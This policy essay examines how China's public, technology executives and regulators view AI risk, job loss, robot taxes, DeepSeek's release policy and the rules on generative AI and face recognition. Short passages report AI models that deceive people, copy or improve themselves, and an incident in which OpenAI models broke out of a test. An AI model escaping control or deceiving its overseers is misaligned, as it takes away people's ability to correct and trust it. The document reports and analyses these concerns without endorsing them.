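In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, went to Shanghai and warned the World AI Conference that developing AI was like keeping a tiger cub as a pet. The owner has to either be sure the tiger will not want to kill anyone when it grows up or get rid of it. Hinton said that getting rid of AI is unrealistic because it is so useful, so people have to learn how to make it benign.

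Hinton also proposed an international network of safety institutes to research methods for preventing AI from seizing power from people. He argued that countries will not share their most capable AI but could share those methods, because no government wants that to happen.

Chinese technology sites published translations of Hinton's speech, and its tiger comparison suited headlines. Chinese already has an idiom for the same mistake, 养虎为患, "to rear a tiger and invite disaster". Li Qiang, China's premier, also spoke at the event's opening ceremony and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Around the same time, Hinton joined Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese and foreign scientists in a statement calling for advanced AI to remain under human control.

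The visit was therefore prominent, and nobody seems to have tried to suppress its message, but it probably had little effect on the wider public. An essay in Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t* says that Hinton's warnings have rarely led to serious conversation among the Chinese public or in the industry. The writer accepts Qian's argument about the 1990s layoffs but wonders why AI never seems to provoke a deeper fear than unemployment. This is one writer's impression, though it fits the survey of elite students.

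### Warnings as foreign news

On 8 September 2026 the American site Axios reported new extinction warnings from three Anthropic researchers. Two days later the website of Guangming Daily, another party newspaper, carried a Global Times report on them. Its headline, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, was "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'". The report also included the qualification that the danger was not imminent.

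Officials were less welcoming. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing development of the most advanced AI worldwide, with China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. Beijing published its own updated framework on AI risks, so its objection was partly to who would set the terms.

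Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about AI's dangers in the same week. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen was mainly concerned that people would use deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale psychological manipulation to undermine social stability, and then about cyberattacks that expose personal data. He must have known about the American warnings, which were widely reported. He may have doubted them, or thought that a public essay by a security minister was the wrong place to discuss them.

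### Little interest, or a few readers who matter

A simple interpretation is that Chinese people can easily find the arguments about catastrophic risk, but few care. Bookshops have sold the main works for a decade, and Hinton spoke at the country's most prominent AI conference. Elite students are among the people in China most likely to read such books, yet few of those in Corvino and Li's survey saw AI as a threat to human existence. The success of *The Wandering Earth 2* is consistent with this, because people can enjoy a frightening story without thinking it describes a real danger.

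Books on AI risk may have more influence than their small readership suggests, because their readers include scientists who advise the government. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reviewed statements by Chinese scholars and policymakers and found clear recognition of long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or rapidly improves its own abilities. An influential minority of scholars was also worried about existential risk. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thinks the main obstacle to living safely with AI is human behaviour rather than the technology.

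The two interpretations are compatible, and the evidence supports a version of each. There is little sign that the general public has taken up the warnings, but a few senior scientists clearly have. Those scientists read English and meet Western colleagues at conferences, so they did not need a translated book or a film to learn about the danger. Translations probably matter more for students, journalists and officials outside the field, but no study appears to have traced what these groups read or whether it changed their views.

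## What Chinese technology executives say about AI danger

Most of the well-known warnings from Chinese technology executives are about jobs. In the second half of 2026, several executives also discussed losing control of AI, but they disagreed about what to do.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Danger discussed | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee, investor | Readers of his book *AI Superpowers* | Job loss | Redistribution |
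| August 2019 | Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Job loss, machines surpassing people | No restrictions |
| March 2024 | Robin Li, head of Baidu | CCTV viewers | The end of programming as a job | No restrictions |
| August 2025 | Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree | Reporters | Robots doing human work | Redistribution |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, head of Alibaba | Alibaba's cloud computing conference | Superintelligence, mainly as a goal | No restrictions |
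| November 2025 | Chen Deli, DeepSeek researcher | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Job loss | Company responsibility |
| November 2025 | Richard Liu, founder of the online retailer JD.com | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Job loss | State rules, redistribution |
| June 2026 | Richard Liu | Business leaders | Job loss | Company retraining |
| September 2026 | Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman | Reporters | Risks seen in the most advanced laboratories | Faster development, balanced with risk management |
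| September 2026 | Zhang Hongjiang, investor | Forum in Singapore | Misuse, loss of control | International supervision |
| October 2026 | Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 | Video podcast | Loss of control | More attention to security |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek, in a written policy | Readers of its website | Misuse, manipulation, loss of control | Company self-restraint |

### Warnings about work

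In April 2017 Jack Ma told entrepreneurs in Zhengzhou that the next 30 years would bring much more pain than happiness, as technology disrupted one industry after another. He was far more optimistic two years later, when he debated Elon Musk in Shanghai and said he did not see AI as a threat. Musk called this "famous last words" and argued that computers would become far smarter than people. Ma answered that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. He expected AI to let people work three days a week, four hours a day. He wanted schools to change but proposed no limits on the technology.

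Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China before he became an investor, was more worried about jobs. He estimated in *AI Superpowers* that within 10 to 20 years AI would be technically able to do 40% to 50% of American jobs. He proposed a government stipend for people who care for others, do community work or study.

Robin Li told CCTV in 2024 that programming would disappear as a profession because anyone who could speak would be able to program. Later that year he said AI would take 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs. In a 2023 speech in Beijing, he said the greatest threat to humanity was an end to innovation.

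DeepSeek's warning attracted attention partly because the company rarely appears in public. Reuters reported the remarks by Chen Deli, a DeepSeek representative, from Wuzhen on 7 November 2025, and RTHK carried the story as *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Chen expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and thought it could take over the rest of human work in 10 to 20. He was "extremely positive about the technology" but pessimistic about its effect on society, and said technology companies would have to act as a "defender". DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* adds that he wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear.

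Richard Liu made more radical proposals at the same conference. According to the transcript in *JD.com Founder Envisions 'Unmanned Era' with One-Hour Workweeks* (Zhang, 2025), he said JD.com's own staff had felt anxious about unemployment while developing automated equipment. As a solution, he proposed a law limiting the working week to one day or even one hour, which drew laughter and applause. He also wanted highly profitable technology monopolies to pay 90% of their profits in tax, to support unemployed and elderly people, education and public services. The tax matters more than the shorter week, because a courier who now works 50 hours would need 50 times the hourly pay to earn the same in one hour.

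In 2026 Liu told a business forum that robots would replace JD.com's 700,000 couriers "sooner or later", according to The Next Web's *JD.com says robots will replace its 700,000 couriers*. The company had signed contracts with about 120 schools to retrain couriers for work such as robot maintenance, which comes to nearly 6,000 couriers per school. Liu had also promised not to fire any front-line worker replaced by a machine. JD.com could keep that promise and still employ far fewer people by not hiring when couriers leave.

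### Should robots pay tax?

In an interview reported by Cheng (2025) in *Unitree cuts robot prices for wider mkt penetration*, Wang Xingxing suggested that the government could tax robots once they were capable of "a large share of human work". His example was a robot that ploughs new farmland and gives part of the output to the state, much as a worker pays income tax.

The example is unusually simple because the robots do all the work. If robots and people shared an assembly line, the tax office would have to decide how much of the output came from the robots. The public policy scholar Michael Ahn, quoted by Huanqiu, lists other decisions, including which industries and uses of AI to tax, and whether the robot's maker or the employer should pay. He recommends international cooperation so that the first country to introduce the tax is not at a disadvantage.

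Cai Lei, a former vice-president of JD.com, opposes a robot tax. According to ChinaTalk, he argues that China should prioritize the international competition for technological leadership, and that the tax would take resources from the companies furthest ahead in adopting automation.

A robotics expert interviewed by Huanqiu took a position between the two. The expert accepted the main argument for the tax, that automation shrinks the wages that fund public services and social insurance. But few humanoid robots are in commercial use, so the expert thought a tax now could stifle the industry and preferred small trials and subsidies for robots that work alongside people. This is compatible with Wang's proposal, since Wang also wanted to wait until robots could do much more. Cai's objection is harder to satisfy, because a country that won't tax robots while it has foreign rivals may never tax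 them.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Some executives want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu told Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. He was optimistic about how people would work with it. In January 2026 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said he had asked his company's chatbot whether to continue developing AI that might threaten humanity. The chatbot replied that giving up would limit what human civilisation could achieve, and Yang agreed.

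Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more doubtful about the timetable, saying in 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but remain far behind in others. Zhipu had nevertheless signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks it could not keep within set limits. MiniMax and Lee's company, 01.AI, joined later. In December 2026 MiniMax released a new model, M4, and the tests it published included one labelled RSI, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策；预测市场平台显示黄仁勋离职概率走高*. The initials usually stand for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Safety researchers watch this ability as a possible route to loss of control, but companies can also advertise it.

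Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has given one of the clearest warnings. In 2024 he and other scientists signed a statement setting five red lines for AI, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving people. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, he said in an interview in Singapore that he feared AI might already have crossed some of them, China.com reported. He was most worried that a well-intentioned system could cause damage while carrying out a task, because it can plan its own actions without recognising the danger. He called for countries to work together to supervise AI. He also wanted more resources for testing models "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities", according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider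 Says* (2026).

In an October 2026 conversation with the technology site TMTPost, Zhou Hongyi said that AI would inevitably escape human control. He joked that a company would be embarrassed to claim it had built AGI if its model had not escaped control or tried hacking.

Eric Xu of Huawei drew the opposite lesson. In September 2026 he said that American laboratories have far more computing power, so they may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as concluding that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he also wanted to balance development with managing risk. Qian accepts that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow so easily, since Zhang Hongjiang learned from an American accident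 without having one of his own, and a company that releases a model for public download can't recall it when a danger becomes clear.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek said it acted because of growing evidence that the most advanced general models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026).

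DeepSeek usually releases its models with open weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify them. The filters on its own website do not travel with the weights. The company therefore plans to test every such model without those filters before releasing it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

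- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best models that companies keep under their own control. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval.
- **L3:** It matches or beats those controlled models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if tests show a sufficient safety margin.

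Releasing weights at L2 and above requires approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. The committee draws its members from teams including management, safety, law and product development, and can invite outside experts.

The levels depend on what other companies have released, so the safeguards on a model can weaken even if the model doesn't change. If DeepSeek has a model at L2 for cyberattacks and a rival releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval for that risk. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

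The policy is better evidence of DeepSeek's position than the leaked remarks in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called for "restraint" (克制) at an investor meeting in May 2026. *AI周报|OpenAI遭遇史上首次评测失控事故；梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (郑, 2026) reports that he meant making only a reasonable profit. He was not proposing to slow AI for safety. DeepSeek did not respond when asked to confirm the remarks.

### What the speakers gain

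Political caution may explain what executives leave unsaid. Ma criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, and days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following year, during a wider campaign against technology companies, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. But the campaign began too late to explain his optimism in 2019.

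The party has since become friendlier to the industry. Sun (2025) reports that Ma and Wang both sat in the front row when Xi met entrepreneurs in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links such invitations to the leadership's new confidence after DeepSeek's success. Executives can also discuss job loss at official events. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) describes job loss as a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, yet Chen and Liu both raised it at a government-organised conference.

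Caution probably has more influence on whom they blame. Liu named Nvidia, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft as examples of companies that had grown rich through technology monopolies. All five are American, so a Chinese tax on their profits would be hard to collect, and JD.com is far smaller. The executives warn about companies, machines and criminals, but not about the state's own use of AI for surveillance.

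Commercial interest explains some statements well, though it doesn't prove that the speakers are insincere. Zhou sells security products, and the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a warning about AI escaping control also promotes his business. Huawei sells AI chips, so it gains if Chinese laboratories develop AI faster. JD.com wants permission to use driverless vehicles across the country, and officials may accept automation more readily if the company promises to protect couriers.

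A statement against the speaker's own interest is better evidence of belief. In August 2026 Wang said that Unitree's humanoid robots were not ready for large-scale factory use and were still less efficient than people at simple assembly. Unitree's shares fell 16% that day, their second day of trading, according to Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026). A newly listed company also has good reason not to mislead investors, but Wang was clearly not just advertising. His robot tax, by contrast, would cost him nothing until robots were much more useful.

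DeepSeek gained no obvious benefit from Chen's warning, except the implication that its technology would become very powerful. The December policy could do the company more harm by delaying a release. Liu Xiaojie (刘), who reported on the policy for the business outlet Yicai, notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

### How American laboratory leaders compare

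Leaders of American AI labs have been more explicit about extinction. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chen and Liu, like Ma before them, were talking about a society in which people may have no work.

The difference is smaller on jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, sooner than Chen expected serious losses. He also suggested that AI companies, including his own, might pay the government about 3% of the revenue from their models, a much less drastic proposal than Liu's 90% tax on profits.

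Chinese and American leaders disagree most about how fast to develop AI. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that leading laboratories must slow the improvement of their models. Musk agreed, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (Global Times, 2026) attributed these calls to a wish to keep control of the market, noting that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that in December Chinese AI experts also rejected a slowdown, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

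The accusation of self-interest became harder to defend in November, when OpenAI said it had paused internal model training to meet safety standards and Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. Such delays are expensive, although leading companies can bear them more easily than those trying to catch up. DeepSeek's policy relies mainly on withholding releases, so the company could keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release.

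Chinese technology executives share some of their American counterparts' worries about AI. Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), sees "more similarities than differences" in the two countries' safety concerns. DeepSeek's four risks would be familiar in any American laboratory, and Zhang Hongjiang's priorities are close to Amodei's.

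### Reaching the public

Some of these statements travelled beyond business audiences. In an internal speech in May 2026, Liu promised to protect JD.com's 900,000 jobs. The promise became known through a video circulating on Chinese social media, according to The Next Web's *JD.com’s founder vows to protect 900,000 jobs from AI*. A Weibo video account posted the news of DeepSeek's policy under two hashtags, as shown in 新浪网's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，DeepSeek最强模型开源将有更严审核* (2026). Neither example shows how many people paid attention.

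Most Chinese respondents in Edelman's survey trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, so executives' warnings about jobs could influence public opinion, as could their reassurances. The share of people who expected AI to replace them rose between Ipsos's 2024 and 2026 surveys. Chen and Liu spoke during that period, but the OpenClaw craze also happened before the second survey, so the cause of the rise can't be determined from the timing.

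Proposals to share AI's gains may have reached fewer people than the warnings. Selena Guo of China Policy told ChinaTalk that the public was not necessarily aware of debates over ideas such as a robot tax.

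## How public concern can reach policy without elections

China's leaders cannot use elections to learn what makes people angry, and their other sources of information are unreliable. People who fear punishment may not criticise a policy, and local officials have little reason to report their own failures. Discontent can therefore stay hidden until a protest surprises the government.

Responsive authoritarianism is the theory that an unelected government answers some public complaints to stay informed and stable. *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017) explains that writing to an official takes time, so people do it only if they need help and think they have a fair chance of getting it. If nobody replies, they stop writing and the government loses the information. Officials therefore have a reason to answer even a harmless question from someone who would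 never protest.

The same government tries to stop people from organising. Officials learn where a problem is when one shopper complains about a face scan, but an association of thousands of shoppers can demand more than officials want to give. The theory fits the evidence that censors concentrate on posts about collective action. Complaints also help the leadership supervise local officials, who might otherwise hide their mistakes.

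### The channels

People with an individual problem can call 12345, the public service hotline, or write to an online mailbox. By 2014, 98% of China's 336 prefecture-level governments, which rank between provinces and counties, had a "mayor's mailbox" on their websites. A general office receives each message and passes it to the relevant bureau, which may explain a rule, cancel a penalty, compensate someone or investigate. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) reports that county offices also send their top officials regular summaries of online complaints.

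Officials also learn about the concerns of people who never contact them. Propaganda and internet offices track what is trending online, and state media companies sell them reports on public opinion. If anger spreads, officials may delete posts, publish a reassuring statement or reconsider a policy. Several influential AI policy specialists independently told Sheehan that the 2024 row over driverless taxis in Wuhan made officials take job losses, and public fear of them, more seriously.

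State media journalists write confidential reports, known as internal reference (内参), on subjects too sensitive to publish. Officials receive different reports according to their rank. If a leader writes an instruction on a report, the ministry concerned has to act. Outsiders can't see these reports, so it is unclear how often they cover AI.

Delegates to the national legislature and members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, submit thousands of proposals a year. The responsible ministry must answer each one but does not have to adopt it. In March 2025, Lei Jun, a delegate who heads the technology company Xiaomi, called for stronger laws against AI imitations of people's faces and voices. Rory Truex, cited by Chen and colleagues, found some agreement between citizens' preferences and delegates' proposals. But ordinary voters do not choose these delegates,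 and some of them run companies that new rules would affect.

Before making most new regulations, an agency publishes a draft for comment (征求意见稿), and companies, experts and citizens can respond. China has no single website for this as comprehensive as the American one, according to *The Eagle and the Dragon*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The CAC accepts comments by email, by post and, for legislative documents, through a justice ministry website. Brussee (2026) notes in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance* that the CAC usually holds only one round of consultation and never publishes the comments. It also holds private meetings with invited participants.

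A court ruling settles one person's dispute, but the authorities can give it wider influence by designating it a "typical case". Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that police, prosecutors and courts are supposed to look for educational value in the cases they handle. Regulators may then issue guidance along the same lines. ChinaTalk suggests that people often sue to find out what Beijing will support as much as to win.

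Workers can take a problem to the official union, which can reach ministries that an independent group could not. Its newspaper, Workers' Daily, ran a four-part series in 2026 on protecting workers' rights as AI spreads. Because the union cannot lead a strike, it has to persuade officials rather than pressure them.

Expert advisers probably have the most direct access to officials. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley said in China Business Review that scholars, think tanks, business associations and law firms now take part in rulemaking where the government allows it. Advisers can tell officials what worries the public, but they can also promote their own views or a company's. Brussee notes that "deep synthesis", the term Chinese rules use for deepfakes and similar content, came from business lobbying. Officials sometimes invite only scholars who already agree with them.

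### What happened when researchers wrote to officials

Chen and colleagues tested what makes officials reply by writing to 2,103 county governments through the forums on their websites. They posed as a man who, like his wife, had lost his job, and who was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. He said a neighbourhood committee had told him that he did not qualify for the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee (低保), a cash benefit for poor households, and asked for help getting it. The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions of the message.

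| What the man added to his request | Counties | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% |
| People around him have the same problem and will work out what to do together | 525 | about 42% |
| He will report the problem to higher officials | 531 | about 40% |
| He is a loyal party member of long standing | 528 | about 36% |

Both threats made a reply more likely, and their effects were too similar to say which worked better. The small increase for party members could be due to chance. The threat of collective action had the clearest effect on replies that anyone could read online, which rose by more than 10 percentage points from 21%. Officials may have wanted the man's neighbours to see the answer too.

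The experiment measured whether officials replied, not whether a poor family received any money. The man only hinted at collective action, and people who organised a protest could expect a much less friendly response. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* dates the replies to May 2014, so officials may behave differently now.

Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to mayors' mailboxes in 2012 and 2013. The supposed writers included migrant workers, unemployed people, graduates and entrepreneurs, who asked about topics such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business tax. Officials gave a helpful answer to 43% of the letters. In similar tests in democracies, the rate ranged from 14% for Brazilian candidates asked about their policies to 78% for American election officials asked about voter identification. The comparison slightly favors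 China, because a Chinese city government has far more staff than an American state legislator.

City governments gave more helpful answers where there had been more labour protests and where the economy relied less on farming. Those with more revenue did no better once the researchers allowed for these differences. This supports the theory that officials respond to public demand, but other differences between the cities could explain the pattern. Migrant workers and graduates received answers at almost the same rate, so officials were not just trying to please better-off people.

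Complaints can also change how companies behave, at least on pollution. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) compared private appeals to environmental regulators with public appeals on social media. The experiment covered nearly 25,000 major polluters, about a third of which were breaking pollution standards at the start. Public appeals substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had much less effect. When the public posts had more likes and shares, regulators were 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to inspect the site, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

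Many complaints about AI are more like pollution complaints than requests for benefits, because the harm is already happening and a company is responsible. But the pollution complaints asked regulators to enforce existing standards, which is easier than persuading a ministry to write new ones.

### Do public comments change rules?

*Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,233 consultations that Chinese ministries and local governments held between 2004 and 2020. Officials publicly answered the comments in 49% of the consultations. Of the answers that took a position, 72% agreed with all or most of the comments.

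These figures probably make the system look more open than it is. Balla and colleagues checked 58 government websites and could use only the 16 that published both comments and responses. Only two of the 26 central ministries did so, and they responded more slowly than local governments, gave shorter answers and agreed with comments less often. The transport ministry, for example, received 221 comments on river safety rules and planned to adopt 53. More than half of the consultations with a known number of comments received seven or fewer.

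An official can agree with a comment without changing the rule, and Balla and colleagues warn that some answers may be just for show. They cite stronger evidence from Yoel Kornreich's study of a 2008 consultation on health care, which found that the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments asked for a change.

Public comments may even affect politically sensitive drafts. In 2023 the legislature proposed punishing actions "harming national sentiments", a phrase the study *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* describes as vaguely defined. Tens of thousands of people commented, and the legislature dropped the wording from a later draft. Legal scholars had also criticised it, so the public comments may not have been the only reason.

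Brussee compared 25 drafts by the CAC, the agency that matters most for AI rules, with their final versions. One of his measures divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, so two texts with the same vocabulary score 1. Drafts changed much more on subjects where the CAC probably had weaker views, such as consumer protection (median score 0.53), than on subjects where it probably had strong views, such as censorship (0.78). Drafts also tended to change more when more agencies issued the final text.

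Whether a subject was controversial made no overall difference to how much the rules changed. But rules on personal information changed a lot, while rules on online content changed little, although both are controversial. Brussee points out that people who object to censorship are objecting to the state, whereas privacy disputes are often between citizens and companies. This evidence is weak, because there were only 25 documents and Brussee had to estimate which subjects were controversial without being able to read the comments.

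### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Brussee notes that none of the ten experts who contributed to an online forum on the draft explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. The final text, dated 10 July, was much more lenient than the draft.

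| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Developing and using generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public, but not research or internal use |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Unlawful output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies must stop, remove and report it, with no three-month deadline |
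| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Checking users' identities | Required | No specific requirement |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension, termination or a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No fines or termination |
| Who issued the rules | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

The government kept its main political controls. Companies still had to uphold "socialist core values", and services that could influence public opinion needed a security assessment. Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows that the final text also added national security and citizens' rights to its stated aims.

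There is little sign that ordinary citizens caused the changes. Some may have asked for looser rules, but most changes helped companies. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* lists the ban on profiling among the dropped requirements, and users worried about privacy would probably have wanted to keep it.

Companies and experts had more obvious influence. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several changes to feedback from legal experts, research institutes linked to the industry ministry, and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. Some Chinese experts also published their criticisms and sent them to the CAC. They pointed out that companies could not guarantee that a model's output was always true. A picture of a dragon, for example, shows an animal that does not exist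 but may accurately represent folklore. The final text addressed several of the critics' objections, although this does not prove that they caused the changes.

Other ministries also had reasons to want a softer text. The heads of all seven issuing agencies signed the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published. These agencies included the planning agency (the NDRC) and the science and industry ministries, all of which promote AI. The final text added provisions encouraging innovation. Brussee found that, among the CAC documents he compared, it ranked second both in how much it had changed and in its number of issuing agencies. He suggests that companies could have argued that falling behind the United States was itself a security risk. China's leaders were already worried about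 falling behind, so the CAC had good reason to listen.

Companies and ministries may have privately settled some of the revisions before the public consultation ended. Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the final version internally 13 days later, according to Sun and Zeng. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months between draft and final text unusually quick.

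Experts and companies probably showed the CAC which parts of the draft were unworkable, and leaders and ministries that wanted faster development made it willing to revise it. A draft for comment can therefore change a great deal, but this one is better evidence that businesses influence policy than that public fears about AI do.

### Which fears should get through

The theory and experiments suggest that a worry about AI is most likely to influence policy if it concerns a specific harm that people already experience. Officials learn something new from such a complaint and can see which bureau should deal with it. The complaint should have more effect if many people share it and might protest. Officials can also act more easily when the public blames a company, because they can help without admitting that the state was wrong.

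| Concern | Are people already affected? | Whom do they blame? | Could it cause unrest? | Predicted public influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless face scans in shops | Yes | Companies | Possibly | Strong |
| AI companions that harm children | Yes | Companies | Possibly | Strong |
| Losing a job to AI | Some are, and many expect to be | Employers | Yes | Strong on dismissals, weaker on the spread of AI |
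| Government surveillance | Yes | The state | Yes | Weak |
| Extinction or loss of control | No | No clear target in China | Unlikely for now | Very weak |

Job loss is a difficult case because the government wants companies to adopt the technology that threatens workers. Officials can reduce this conflict by helping people who have lost their jobs or by making employers bear some of the cost. The theory therefore predicts measures like these before any general limit on the use of AI at work.

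Fear of human extinction has almost none of the features that should make a concern influential. There are no current victims who could write to a mayor's mailbox, and no city bureau could investigate. There is also little evidence that many people in China share this fear. Acting on it might require slower development of the most advanced AI, which conflicts with the leadership's wish to catch up with the United States. By contrast, the state gives up very little when it stops a shop from scanning faces without good reason.

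The government may still act on catastrophic risk. Senior scientists can raise it with officials directly, and the 2025 governance framework already discusses loss of control. But policies on catastrophic risk will probably come mainly from experts, events abroad and leaders' own judgement rather than from public pressure. Consistent with this, the 21 articles of the April 2023 draft covered political content, discrimination, privacy and even excessive reliance on chatbots, but not loss of control. A serious accident in China could quickly make public pressure more important, because there would then be victims and probably a company to blame.

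### Reasons for doubt

Official responses may be mostly symbolic. In both letter-writing experiments, an official could count as responsive by explaining a rule or saying which office to contact. Such answers help the person who asked, but they may also calm people and so reduce the pressure to change policy.

The best evidence that officials respond to public concern also comes from local governments, but central agencies write the main AI rules. A city government can make one gym remove a face scanner without affecting gyms elsewhere. Central ministries may hear about many such disputes, but the consultation research suggests that they are less willing than local governments to accept what the public asks for.

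A new rule may also already have been in development before people complained. China first required labels on AI-generated content in a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which authorities barely enforced, according to Sheehan. They developed the requirement through further rules and technical standards until late 2025. Someone who looked only at the final stage might attribute the rule to a recent deepfake scandal, although officials had been working on it for four years.

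Cases where public concern influenced policy are easier to find than cases where it failed to. Authorities decide which rulings become typical cases, and censors can remove evidence of complaints that went nowhere. State media may also publicise a grievance because officials have already decided to act on it, so the coverage appears before the rule and looks like its cause.

Convincing evidence of public influence would be a case in which people complained before officials announced any plans, then won a specific protection that companies or a powerful ministry had opposed. The evidence would be stronger still if officials did not regulate a similar technology that caused no outcry.

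## Public backlash and the rules on face recognition and algorithms

China's rules on face recognition and recommendation algorithms both followed years of public complaint, so they are a good test of whether complaints make a difference. In 2018 CCTV and Tencent's research institute surveyed 8,000 people about AI, and 76.3% saw some forms of it as a threat to their privacy. Soo's *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* reports that only about a third saw AI as a threat to their jobs, and that respondents also thought it had great potential.

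### Complaints about face scans, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018 Robin Li of Baidu said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024), a study of why China has privacy laws, describes the angry reaction. One reply, which received more than ten thousand likes, imagined a diner who keeps ordering beef in a restaurant that has only caterpillars. When the diner gives in, the writer concludes that Chinese people are more willing to eat caterpillars. The World Economic Forum (2019) suggested that the Chinese public became aware of privacy as an issue in 2018 and 2019.

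Face recognition was a particular concern. In a 2019 survey of 6,600 internet users in four countries, 17% of Chinese respondents accepted its use by private companies, compared with 20% in Britain and 30% in the United States. This is a rare case in which people in China favoured a use of AI less than Americans did. In another survey that year, 75% of 6,100 people in China wanted the option of identifying themselves in a traditional way instead of by face recognition.

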